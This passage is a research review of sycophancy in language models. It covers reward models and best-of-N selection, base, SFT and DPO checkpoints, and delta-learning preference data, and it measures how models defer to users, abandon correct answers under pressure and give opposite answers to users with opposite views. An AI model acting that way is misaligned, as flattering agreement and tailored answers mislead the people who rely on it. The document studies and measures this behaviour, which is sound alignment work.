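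This protection has two limits. The model must still be certain after reading the user's opinion, so a model that answers a neutral question with 99% confidence but becomes unsure after reading the father's opinion is not protected. Certainty also protects only against a limited amount of pressure to agree. If agreement earns one extra unit of reward, a model that starts out 99% sure of "no" still answers "no" to the father 97% of the time at β = 1, but only 40% of the time at β = 5.

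A learned preference for agreement could help explain why released models change their factual answers only slightly with the user but change their advice and moral verdicts much more. The answer to a factual question has usually appeared many times in a model's pretraining data, while the model may be close to undecided about a dispute between a mother and daughter. The same preference would therefore affect its verdict much more than its factual answer. Other explanations also fit this pattern. For example, raters may reward agreement more in personal conversations.

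### Tests of the mechanism

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training, by drawing N replies from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for it:

change in P(agree) = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the model's replies whose reward is no higher than the given reply's. When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring replies, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies are over-represented among them. In the extreme case where every agreeing reply outscores every correction, a model that agrees 20% of the time would return an agreeing reply with probability 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. If every correction outscored every agreeing reply, the model would almost never return an agreeing reply at N = 4.

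Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions to which a user adds a wrong guess or a challenge. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the replies with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" after the language model's first answer.

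They then applied best-of-N to a separate SFT model. As N grew, the model agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A version of the same model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. This is good evidence that a model's behaviour shifts in the direction the reward favours.

The 30–40% figure is weaker evidence that rewards lean towards agreement, because the reward models favoured correction on the remaining 60–70% of prompts. The figure may also partly reflect style. Shapira and colleagues instructed the model to support the user in one set of replies and to put accuracy first in the other, but they did not control for length or warmth. Style can strongly affect a reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues found that adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced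 the accuracy of their five reward models by an average of 22.6%. If corrections tend to be more hedged than agreement, they may receive lower rewards for that reason alone. The three reward models Shapira and colleagues used were also small compared with commercial systems.

In Anthropic's earlier experiments, selecting replies with the Claude 2 preference model reduced sycophancy, but much less than a better judge would have. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies made an assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. However, the assistant was consistently more sycophantic than when the same preference model was first given a request for truthful replies. In another test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the preference model to choose the best of 4,096 replies. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75%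 of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the choice was made by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

One of these experiments comes close to measuring the two-user gap. The researchers asked for comments on the same argument, once as a user who said he really liked it and once as a user who said he really disliked it, and measured how much more positive the comments to the first user were. This difference grew during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, and during that of a second assistant, which Anthropic trained against a different preference model. The difference was already there when reinforcement learning began, so that stage did not create all of it.

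### From agreement to incoherence

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so their theorems cover the father's conversation but not the teacher's. The following extension to both users is this report's own.

Suppose that, before preference training, the model answers "no" to the sugar question with log-odds l, whichever user is asking. Suppose also that a reply earns a bonus of a if it agrees with the user, and that replies do not otherwise differ in reward. "No" earns the bonus with the teacher and "yes" earns it with the father. Multiplying each probability by e^(βr) adds βa to the log-odds of "no" in the teacher's conversation and subtracts it in the father's:

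log-odds of "no" for the teacher = l + βa

log-odds of "no" for the father = l − βa

difference = 2βa

The difference in log-odds does not depend on l, but the two-user gap does, because it is a difference in probabilities. The table shows the results for several starting points.

| "No" before training | "No" to the teacher, βa = 1 | "No" to the father, βa = 1 | Two-user gap, βa = 1 | Two-user gap, βa = 3 |
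|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 92% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 98% | 87.5% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97% | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The most likely answer to the father changes only if βa is at least as large as l. A model that starts at 80% and has βa = 1 still says "no" to him more often than not, despite a gap of 0.32.

The reward doesn't penalise a model for contradicting itself across conversations, because it scores each conversation separately. When two users disagree, a model that gives both the same answer earns the agreement bonus only from the user who shares that view, while a model that tailors its answer earns the bonus from both. The tailored answers lose reward only if one of them has some other fault, such as being false.

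### Where the argument is weakest

In many labelling projects, the person who judges the replies did not write the prompt, so a rater reading the father's message has no belief of her own to defend. Anthropic's researchers tested this situation by showing each pair of replies to five crowd-workers who were not the users holding the misconception and who could not look anything up. The crowd-workers tended to prefer the helpful correction to the sycophantic reply, though less reliably for harder misconceptions.

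People seem to be more easily pleased when they judge replies to their own messages. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which users rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the models again, and in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that reward models trained on such self-judged comparisons will be more sycophantic than those trained on independent ratings. If they are right, the risk is greatest when a company trains on ratings from its own users. Shapira and colleagues also cite an account by OpenAI that attributes worse behaviour in its models to too much weight on short-term preference signals.

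The conjecture is based on the possibility that raters prefer replies that match their own beliefs. The effect on coherence depends on who does the rating. If the father rates replies to his own message, preferring his own opinion means preferring agreement with the user, which adds to a. If an independent rater who believes the sugar myth judges both conversations, she prefers "yes" in both, and the reward pushes the model towards the same wrong answer for everyone. This harms accuracy but doesn't make the two answers differ. An independent rater adds to a only if she rewards agreement for its own sake, for example because contradicting the user seems rude.

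Many raters also value correction. Truthfulness earned a reply extra votes in hh-rlhf, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, cite research in which it was the quality that people most often demanded of AI. To include this in the calculation, let c be the extra reward that "no" earns from raters whoever the user is, because it is true or because they believe it:

log-odds of "no" for the teacher = l + β(c + a)

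log-odds of "no" for the father = l + β(c − a)

The log-odds for the two users still differ by 2βa, but a large c moves the answers to both users towards "no", where the same difference in log-odds makes a smaller difference in probability. Take a model that starts undecided, with βa = 1 and βc = 2. After training, it says "no" to the teacher 95% of the time and to the father 73% of the time. This gap of 22 percentage points is about half what it would be without the reward for truth.

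In this example the model has become less sycophantic towards the father, endorsing his mistake in 27% of its replies instead of half. But it has also become less coherent, because it used to treat the two users identically. A study that tested only users with false beliefs would record an improvement. Similarly, on the 60–70% of prompts where Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favoured correction, the reward for accuracy may outweigh the reward for agreement without cancelling it. Training would then still make the model answer the two users differently. Their experiments can't show whether this happens, because that would require comparing rewards for the same answer when one user believes it and another denies it.

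Moral and political questions often have no agreed answer for raters to reward, so c may be close to zero or may vary from rater to rater. Little then offsets the reward for agreeing with the user. A starting model is also likely to be least certain on these questions, so if the argument is right, the gaps should be largest there.

The size of βa in practice is unknown. If matching the user's views raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, then a is about 0.24, and β would have to be about 4 for βa to equal 1, as in the table. Developers' choice of β, the scale of their rewards and the mix of prompts all affect the result. Yang and colleagues' measurements of open models suggest that the effect is often small, since preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

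The calculation also assumes that the starting model gives both users the same answer. If that model already favours each user's view by d log-odds, the difference after training is 2(d + βa), and testing only the trained model cannot show how much of that difference came from training.

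## Is deference to the user already present before preference training?

Most of the open models that researchers have measured defer to users before preference training. Base models shift their answers towards a view stated in the prompt, and by the end of supervised fine-tuning, models usually agree with users about as often as they do after preference training. Preference training then makes some models more deferential and others less so. It can also change which questions a model defers on.

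### The earlier disagreement

Researchers disagreed for several years about whether base models defer to users. As Yao and colleagues recount, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this sycophancy. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of the PaLM model with at least 62 billion parameters. It grew with model size, and training on instructions increased it further. The same year, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later, instruction-trained models clearly agreed with the user.

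The results still conflicted in 2026. Prakhar Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models barely defer to users, while Rifo Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters dropped about half their answers when challenged.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that some studies measured deference and others measured capitulation. The second is that most counted changed answers, a number that depends partly on how sure the model was initially.

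### Firmness and push

To separate these influences, Yao and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five lineages. A lineage is a base model and the checkpoints trained from it. The lineages were Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked each question once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability the model gave to each answer letter.

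Firmness is the lead of the model's own answer over the named alternative before anyone states a view. Push is how much of that lead the added sentence removes:

firmness = ln[P(own answer) / P(named answer)] without the sentence

push = firmness − ln[P(own answer) / P(named answer)] with the sentence

A model can choose the named answer only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. The table works through the sugar question for two invented models, assuming the teacher's view has as much push as the father's, in the opposite direction.

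| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "No" when nobody states a view | 80% | 99% |
| Firmness | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| Push of the user's view | 0.98 | 2.50 |
| "No" to the father | 60% | 89% |
| "No" to the teacher | 91% | 99.9% |
| Two-user gap | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The father's opinion has about two and a half times as much push on the trained model as on the base model, but the trained model's answers differ less between the two users. Neither model's most likely answer changes. If the base model had started at 65% instead of 80%, its firmness would have been 0.62, and the same push would have changed its most likely answer to "yes".

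A test that counts how often a model changes its answer can therefore make the model look resistant to users when it is only highly confident in its answers. Firmness is useful because it makes answers more consistent across users, but it protects wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions.

Training after the base stage made the models favor their chosen answers much more strongly. The median lead of a model's answer over its second choice grew by a factor of roughly two to twenty, depending on the lineage and the set of questions. In Olmo 2 the lead grew at every stage, and in Tülu 3 it grew during both SFT and DPO. Knowledge did not grow to match, and Mistral correctly answered 58% of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, both before and after this training. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 0.89 or more,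 well above their accuracy.

### How base models respond to a stated view

Yao and colleagues tried 40 sentences that each named an option, varying who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they spoke. For each checkpoint, they took the questions that the model had answered correctly, used each sentence to name a wrong answer, and ranked the sentences by their average push toward that answer.

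The sentences already had much the same order of influence in the base models as in the released models. The researchers took ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim influences the model more than a bare mention of the option, and checked whether each had the same result in the base model and the released model. Across five model lineages and four sets of questions, 196 of the 200 checks agreed. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 100 would agree.

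This is strong evidence that pretraining teaches models to treat claims from different people differently. It doesn't show that later training leaves deference unchanged, because the checks compare only the order of the sentences and not the size of their effects. In base models, the effects of the strongest and weakest sentences differed by only one or two log-odds. The user's opinion and the professor's each had an effect about one log-odds larger than that of a bare mention. In Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, training between the base model and release preserved the ranking but raised that advantage to between two and four log-odds. In Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, the advantage stayed roughly the same.

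Base models also shift toward a suggested answer partly because seeing its letter makes them more likely to write it, which isn't deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. The extra log-odds for the user's opinion is a better estimate of deference, and it is enough to move an undecided model from 50% to 73%.

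A user who insisted on an answer usually influenced the base models more than a professor who did the same, even though the professor was the better source. In larger base models, the professor's influence grew relative to the user's. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, the user's influence was 0.5 log-odds greater than the professor's at 7 billion parameters and 0.5 log-odds smaller at the largest size. But the total influence of the user's opinion did not shrink with size, so larger base models were not less deferential overall.

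A base model has no assistant role, so its behaviour in such tests could be hard to interpret. The researchers therefore tested every model with both plain-text and chat-formatted prompts. The format affected some details but neither created nor removed deference.

### Objections after an answer

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues let the model answer first and then had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly into five groups by firmness. The base models mostly kept their answers, dropping almost none in the firmest group and at most 20% in any other group, except for Qwen2.5 in its two least firm groups. The test did not work for the Olmo 2 base model, which stopped answering with a letter.

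Every checkpoint after the base stage gave in to the user more than its base model did, including those that had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no preference training. The released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

Only Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 had separate checkpoints for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training (DPO), and DPO had opposite effects on them. Tülu 3 capitulated most often after SFT and less often after DPO. Olmo 2 capitulated more often after SFT and more often still after DPO. Camila Blank and colleagues, whose work Yao and colleagues cite, found that capitulation grew mainly during preference training.

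Models gave in much more often when the user named an alternative. After SFT or later training, they adopted the wrong answer in 61–100% of cases when the user replied "I think the answer is B", compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. In several models, how firmly the model held its answer no longer made much difference, and every Olmo 2 checkpoint after the base stage gave up all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so assistant training doesn't inevitably produce this weakness.

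Base models did change some answers when an objection named an alternative. The Llama 3.1 base model switched about half of its answers, however firm they were. The finding that base models don't capitulate therefore applies mainly to objections that offer no alternative. That finding also comes from small models that answered with a single letter, so a model that reasons first, or faces repeated objections, could behave differently.

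### Scores before and after preference training

Yang and colleagues used three tests to examine the training stages more directly in three model families with public checkpoints and mostly public training data: Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

In SycEval, a model answers questions in mathematics and medicine, and a user then disputes its answers. The score is the share of disputes that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. In the opinion test from Perez and colleagues, a user describes himself and his views, then asks which side of an argument the model supports. The score is the share of clear answers that take the user's side, so 50% is neutral. For ELEPHANT, the researchers averaged four of its measures, which cover emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

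| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
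| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Over all nine rows, the average change was only about 0.3 points. If preference training were the main source of sycophancy in these models, the scores in the last column should be clearly higher than those in the column before it.

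The opinion test is the most relevant to coherence, and its scores convert roughly into a two-user gap. Suppose a model takes the user's side with probability s, whichever side that is. It asserts a claim with probability s to a user who believes it and 1 − s to one who denies it, so

two-user gap = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

The gap is about 0.43 in the base models of all three families. After SFT it is 0.84 in SmolLM3, 0.59 in Olmo 3 and 0.70 in Tülu 3. Preference training leaves SmolLM3 at 0.84 and raises Olmo 3 to 0.64 and Tülu 3 to 0.84. These figures will be somewhat off if the test has unequal numbers of users on the two sides.

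Measured by the two-user gap, less of Tülu 3's deference was present before preference training than the 92% figure suggests. That figure is the ratio of 84.8% to 92.0%, but a model that ignored the user would still score 50%. The gap at the SFT checkpoint was only 83% of its later value. Preference training accounted for more than a third of the total rise from the base model, and most of that increase came from philosophy questions, where SFT raised the score only from 75.9% to 77.2% and DPO then raised it to 90.4%.

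The base models' high scores may come from predicting what the user would say rather than from deferring to the user. When a message opens with a man's biography and ends with a question about his views, a base model could predict the answer he himself would give. The gap would still be real under this explanation.

SycEval combines several behaviours. Some disputes are plain disagreement, while others include an invented explanation or a fake citation. Half come before the question and half after the model's answer. A model that gives way to a realistic citation may be responding to apparent evidence, so the scores are higher than they would be if they measured only capitulation. The scores also count changed answers, so a firmer model can score lower without giving less weight to the user.

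The ELEPHANT average can hide opposite changes in tone and substance. On posts by people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, preference training with DPO made Olmo 3 warmer but also more likely to question the poster's account. Its rate of emotional validation rose from 74.0% to 87.6%, while its rate of accepting the poster's framing fell from 87.7% to 70.5%.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the test in which a model is given both sides of a moral conflict. Preference training lowered SmolLM3's rate of clearing both narrators from 71% to 47%, although SmolLM3 also failed to give a verdict more often on a related set of posts. The rate rose from 81% to 88% in Olmo 3 and from 97.5% to 99.4% in Tülu 3, where it could not have risen much further. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint also cleared 95% of the posters whom readers had blamed, so it seems to have told almost everyone that they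 were not at fault.

### Sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues looked for the source of these scores in the training examples. They showed each final model 450 opinion questions, once followed by the answer that agreed with the user and once by the other answer. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, and averaged the difference between the two cases. This average gives a direction in the space of activations that should correspond to agreement with the user. They then measured how far each training example lay along that direction.

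On average, SFT examples scored higher for sycophancy than preference examples in Tülu 3, lower in Olmo 3 and the same in SmolLM3. But SFT used about 43 times as many examples as preference training in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in Olmo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were also SFT datasets. The researchers conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

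This evidence is weaker than the test scores. One of the highest-scoring datasets consists of math problems about invented people, such as a father paying for his three children to visit a swimming pool. The solutions aren't sycophantic in any ordinary sense. High-scoring data tended to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly measure style.

The researchers tested the direction by adding it to the models' activations and having another model rate the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The rating rose from 23 to about 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for Olmo 3. The data scores for Olmo 3 are therefore especially hard to interpret.

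Average scores also don't measure the difference between preferred and rejected replies, which is what DPO trains on. If both replies in a pair are equally sycophantic, training on them doesn't push the model to become more so, even if their average score is high. In all three families, the preferred replies scored higher along the direction than the rejected ones, so the preference data did favour this direction even though its average score was unremarkable. Counting examples can't show how much each stage taught the model, because the model learns different things from an example under each method.

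### How much models yield, and on which questions

Three families are a small sample. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lineages through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. Their main test used 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts, and the user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable.

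The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. They ran each account with both verdicts. The user then stated an opinion, objected without naming an alternative, or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The neutral remark matters because early checkpoints often abandon a verdict for no reason. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 did so 46% of the time. Huang and Cai therefore subtract this rate:

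capitulation = P(verdict changes | user states the opposite view) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark)

They also measured deference by putting the user's opinion in the first message, with no earlier verdict. Their score is half the two-user gap. The Olmo 3 base model, which had received no assistant training, scored 0.42, a gap of 0.84. Two users with opposite moral views would therefore usually get opposite verdicts from it.

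The gap was already about 0.67 before the middle stage of Olmo 3's training, which introduced instructions that could have taught the base model to behave like an assistant. Capitulation was more closely tied to this new data, rising from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 training steps on it.

In other lineages, the tendency to yield to users emerged at different stages. K2-Horizon 3.7B, another open model, yielded from its first available pretraining checkpoint. Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, had a capitulation score of only 0.10 at the base stage, which rose to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 lineages, the score changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some and falling in others. Assistant training usually adjusted a tendency that already existed.

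These results seem to contradict those of Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected, but the tests differed. Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the models had chosen themselves, while Huang and Cai challenged verdicts they had supplied, which a model may be less likely to defend. Huang and Cai also tried objections that named no alternative, and the rise at the start of Olmo 3's middle stage was then smaller, from −0.03 to 0.17, and came later. Both studies suggest that base models yield more readily to a stated alternative than to an objection that names none.

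A model's average two-user gap does not show which questions it yields on. Suppose two models each have an average gap of 0.30 over ten questions. The first has a gap of 0.30 on every question. The second gives both users the same answer on seven questions and agrees fully with each user on the other three, so users who disagree on those three topics will always get contradictory answers from it. A third model could have the same average with its gaps on three different topics.

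Huang and Cai found that real models differ in this way even when they share a base model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Hermes 3 8B both come from the Llama 3.1 base. After a user stated the opposite view on the peanut account, the probability that Hermes 3 changed its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's model, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

To find out when these patterns form, the researchers tried to predict how strongly a released model would yield on each account. They first made a prediction from an earlier checkpoint's answers without any pressure, and then added that checkpoint's own pattern of yielding:

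share of error removed = 1 − (error with the pattern of yielding / error without it)

The share of error removed is 100% if the earlier pattern predicts the released model's perfectly, and 0% if it does not improve the prediction. For Tülu 3 8B, the base model's pattern removed 3% of the error, the SFT checkpoint's 44% and the DPO checkpoint's 85%. The best prediction from another model trained from the same base removed 19%. Across the six released models in this comparison, the base model's pattern removed at most 15% and the DPO checkpoint's at least 85%.

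The Tülu 3 figures suggest that preference training substantially changed which questions the model deferred to the user on. An average score can miss this because it can stay the same while deference falls on some questions and rises on others. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, by contrast, the SFT checkpoint already removed 92% of the error, and DPO raised this to only 93%. Later checkpoints also tend to resemble the released model simply because less training separates them from it. These figures can show when the pattern formed, but not that the preference judgments caused it.

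The pattern can help people check a model for incoherence. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, Huang and Cai selected the fifth of accounts on which an earlier checkpoint yielded most to pressure. When they used the DPO checkpoint, 90% of the selected accounts were also in the released model's most sensitive fifth. The figure fell to 50% when they used a model trained differently from the same base, and random selection would give 20%. Selecting the accounts on which the model changed its answer most often without pressure found none of the accounts in that most sensitive fifth. A list of questions that exposes tailoring in one model may therefore miss much of it in another.

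### What remains of the case against preference training

In these models, some deference is often already present before preference training. In the earlier formula for the difference between users after training, 2(d + βa), d is how far the starting model already favours each user's view. Evidence from base and SFT checkpoints shows that d is often well above zero.

The evidence is still consistent with the narrower claim that a reward for agreement can add to existing deference. The opinion scores give a rough estimate of βa. During preference training, the log-odds of siding with the user rose by about 0.7 in Tülu 3 and 0.1 in Olmo 3, and did not rise in SmolLM3. The rise in Tülu 3 was nearly as large as the 0.8 that SFT had added, but it looks smaller in percentages because the model already agreed with most users. These estimates use average scores, which can hide different changes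 on different questions, and they assume that nothing else in the preference data affected agreement.

Preference training may also have influenced the SFT results indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that a sizeable part of the SFT data was written by other companies' leading models, which had gone through preference training themselves. If their replies were sycophantic, SFT would teach the model the same habit, and a developer could attribute it to SFT even though human preferences had shaped the examples. The researchers could not trace this influence because the companies do not publish their full training methods. Such influence can't explain the gap of about 0.67 at the end of Olmo 3's first stage of pretraining unless text written by such models was already common in that stage's data.

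Most of the preference stages that these studies could isolate used DPO or a close variant, and the models were much smaller than leading commercial ones. The studies are therefore a weak test of RLHF with a separate reward model, and they don't test training on ratings from a company's own users. Anthropic's 2023 experiments did use a separate preference model. Their results fit the narrower claim, because the model's answers already differed between users before reinforcement learning, and the difference grew during it.

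## Can preference optimisation increase deference when no rater rewarded agreement?

Preference training can make a model give up correct answers more often even when its preference data show no bias towards agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B dropped a correct answer under pressure 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. The same model's SycEval score barely changed between the SFT and DPO checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested.

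The test measures capitulation, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways without naming another answer, for example with "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong", and the model had to reply with a single letter. After DPO, the model never gave in to one of the objections but gave in to another 92% of the time. The capitulation rate was higher after DPO for ten of the 11, so the increase doesn't depend on one unusual objection.

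### How the preference data were made

The DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs of replies. For nearly half of them, no rater compared the replies. Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply, and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote every rejected one. This recipe, called delta learning, assumes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two replies even when neither is especially good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) supports this assumption with an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred replies. Training Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint on these pairs worked slightly better than training it on Tülu 3's own preference data, whose preferred replies were much better.

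For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 chose a winner and a loser from a pool of 23 open models. The last 10,000 pairs were longer conversations.

Blank and colleagues looked for preference pairs that could have directly taught the model to capitulate. Only 4% of the data had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. Both replies in those pairs did what the user asked, and the preferred one was simply a better answer.

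They also tested the explanation that Shapira and colleagues analysed, in which the data favour whatever view the user expresses. Another language model, Sonnet 5, judged whether each reply in every pair agreed with the user, without knowing which reply was preferred. When only one reply agreed, it was the preferred one in 87.3% of pairs where the user was right, 10.6% where the user was wrong and 49.6% where the claim was unverifiable.

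These figures allow a rough estimate of two quantities from the earlier calculation, the reward a for agreeing with the user and the reward c for the true answer. Agreeing with a user who is right earns c + a, and agreeing with one who is wrong earns a − c:

c + a = ln(0.873 / 0.127) = 1.93

a − c = ln(0.106 / 0.894) = −2.13

So c is about 2.03 and a is about −0.10. The unverifiable claims, where c should have no effect, give −0.02 for a. The estimate uses average win rates and treats all prompts alike, but the data strongly reward truth and, with either value of a, don't reward agreement. A model that learned only these two preferences should have become harder to talk out of a correct answer.

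### Why a student learns the difference between its teachers

The DPO objective contains an implied reward. Rearranging the earlier formula for a trained model gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Here π₀ is the SFT checkpoint, π is the model in training and β again sets the strength of optimisation. (In DPO papers, β usually denotes what is 1/β here.) DPO adjusts π until this reward predicts, through the Bradley-Terry formula, which reply in each pair is preferred.

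With delta learning, that amounts to predicting which teacher wrote which reply. Let p⁺(y) be the probability that the teacher of preferred replies would write y, and p⁻(y) the probability that the teacher of rejected replies would. By Bayes' rule,

P(y is the preferred reply) = p⁺(y)p⁻(y′) / [p⁺(y)p⁻(y′) + p⁺(y′)p⁻(y)]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of ln[p⁺(y) / p⁻(y)]. A reply earns a high reward if the first teacher is much more likely to write it than the second, whether or not it is a good reply. At the exact optimum, the student becomes

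π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × [p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x)]^β / Z

The student therefore learns from the ratio between how often the two teachers do something, and can end up more extreme than either. Qwen3-32B gave in and dropped a correct answer in 13.6% of the tests, and Qwen3-0.6B did so in 0.6%. If the student starts out giving in 12.5% of the time and β is 0.5, giving in gets a weight of 0.125 × √(13.6/0.6) = 0.60, and keeping the answer gets 0.875 × √(86.4/99.4) = 0.82. The student then gives in 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.82) = 42% of the time.

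But the formula describes replies to the kinds of prompt in the training data, which included almost no objections. The student will give in to objections more often only if a difference it learned from ordinary requests carries over to them. The DPO objective doesn't guarantee this, so the argument depends on experiments.

### Swapping the teachers

Blank and colleagues had nine models write new replies to the delta-learning prompts. They then trained 15 students from the same SFT checkpoint, each with a different pair of teachers from one model family. The table shows some of the results. Percentages show how often the students dropped a correct answer, which was 12.5% before this training.

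| Teacher of preferred replies | Teacher of rejected replies | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
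| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The first two students were trained on the same prompts and replies, but with opposite labels. One ended up at 38.1% (the paper's main text gives 35%) and the other at 0.6%. Across all the pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

The preferred teacher was often both the more capable model and the more sycophantic one, so the students could have been responding to some other difference between strong and weak models. The Olmo 2 rows are evidence against this explanation, because the smaller model gave in more often and preferring its replies made the student give in more. The last two rows support it, because Qwen3-14B gave in slightly less than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring its replies nearly doubled the student's rate.

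The high correlation also depends heavily on the six pairs that include Qwen3-0.6B. Among the other pairs, where the teachers' rates differed by less than a factor of three, the log-ratio accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The choice of teachers matters, but their own rates of giving in seem to explain only part of its effect.

Six methods other than DPO that contrast preferred replies with rejected ones also raised the rate, to between 32% and 45%, although two of them made many of the second answers unreadable. Plain SFT on the preferred replies raised it to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Imitating the preferred replies therefore explains some of the rise, and contrasting them with the rejected ones adds to it.

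The clearest comparison comes from Tülu 3, whose official DPO stage lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. That stage used preference pairs that a GPT model had selected from the output of many models. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write the replies, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

### A signal spread across the data

To find the examples responsible for capitulation, Blank and colleagues scored each pair by how closely the difference between its replies, measured in the model's activations, matched the change that DPO had made on the test questions. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce capitulation, although in earlier work on another unwanted behaviour, removing the top 30,000 had eliminated 63% of it.

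They also used a second method to select the 25,000 delta-learning pairs most likely to teach a model to yield to pressure. Students trained on these pairs yielded at most three percentage points more often than students trained on 25,000 random pairs.

Both methods might have missed the right examples. Random samples give more direct evidence that the signal is spread out, because capitulation rose with sample size. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 random delta-learning pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Since about 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official DPO checkpoint, a filter that can't pick out the harmful pairs would have to remove most of the dataset.

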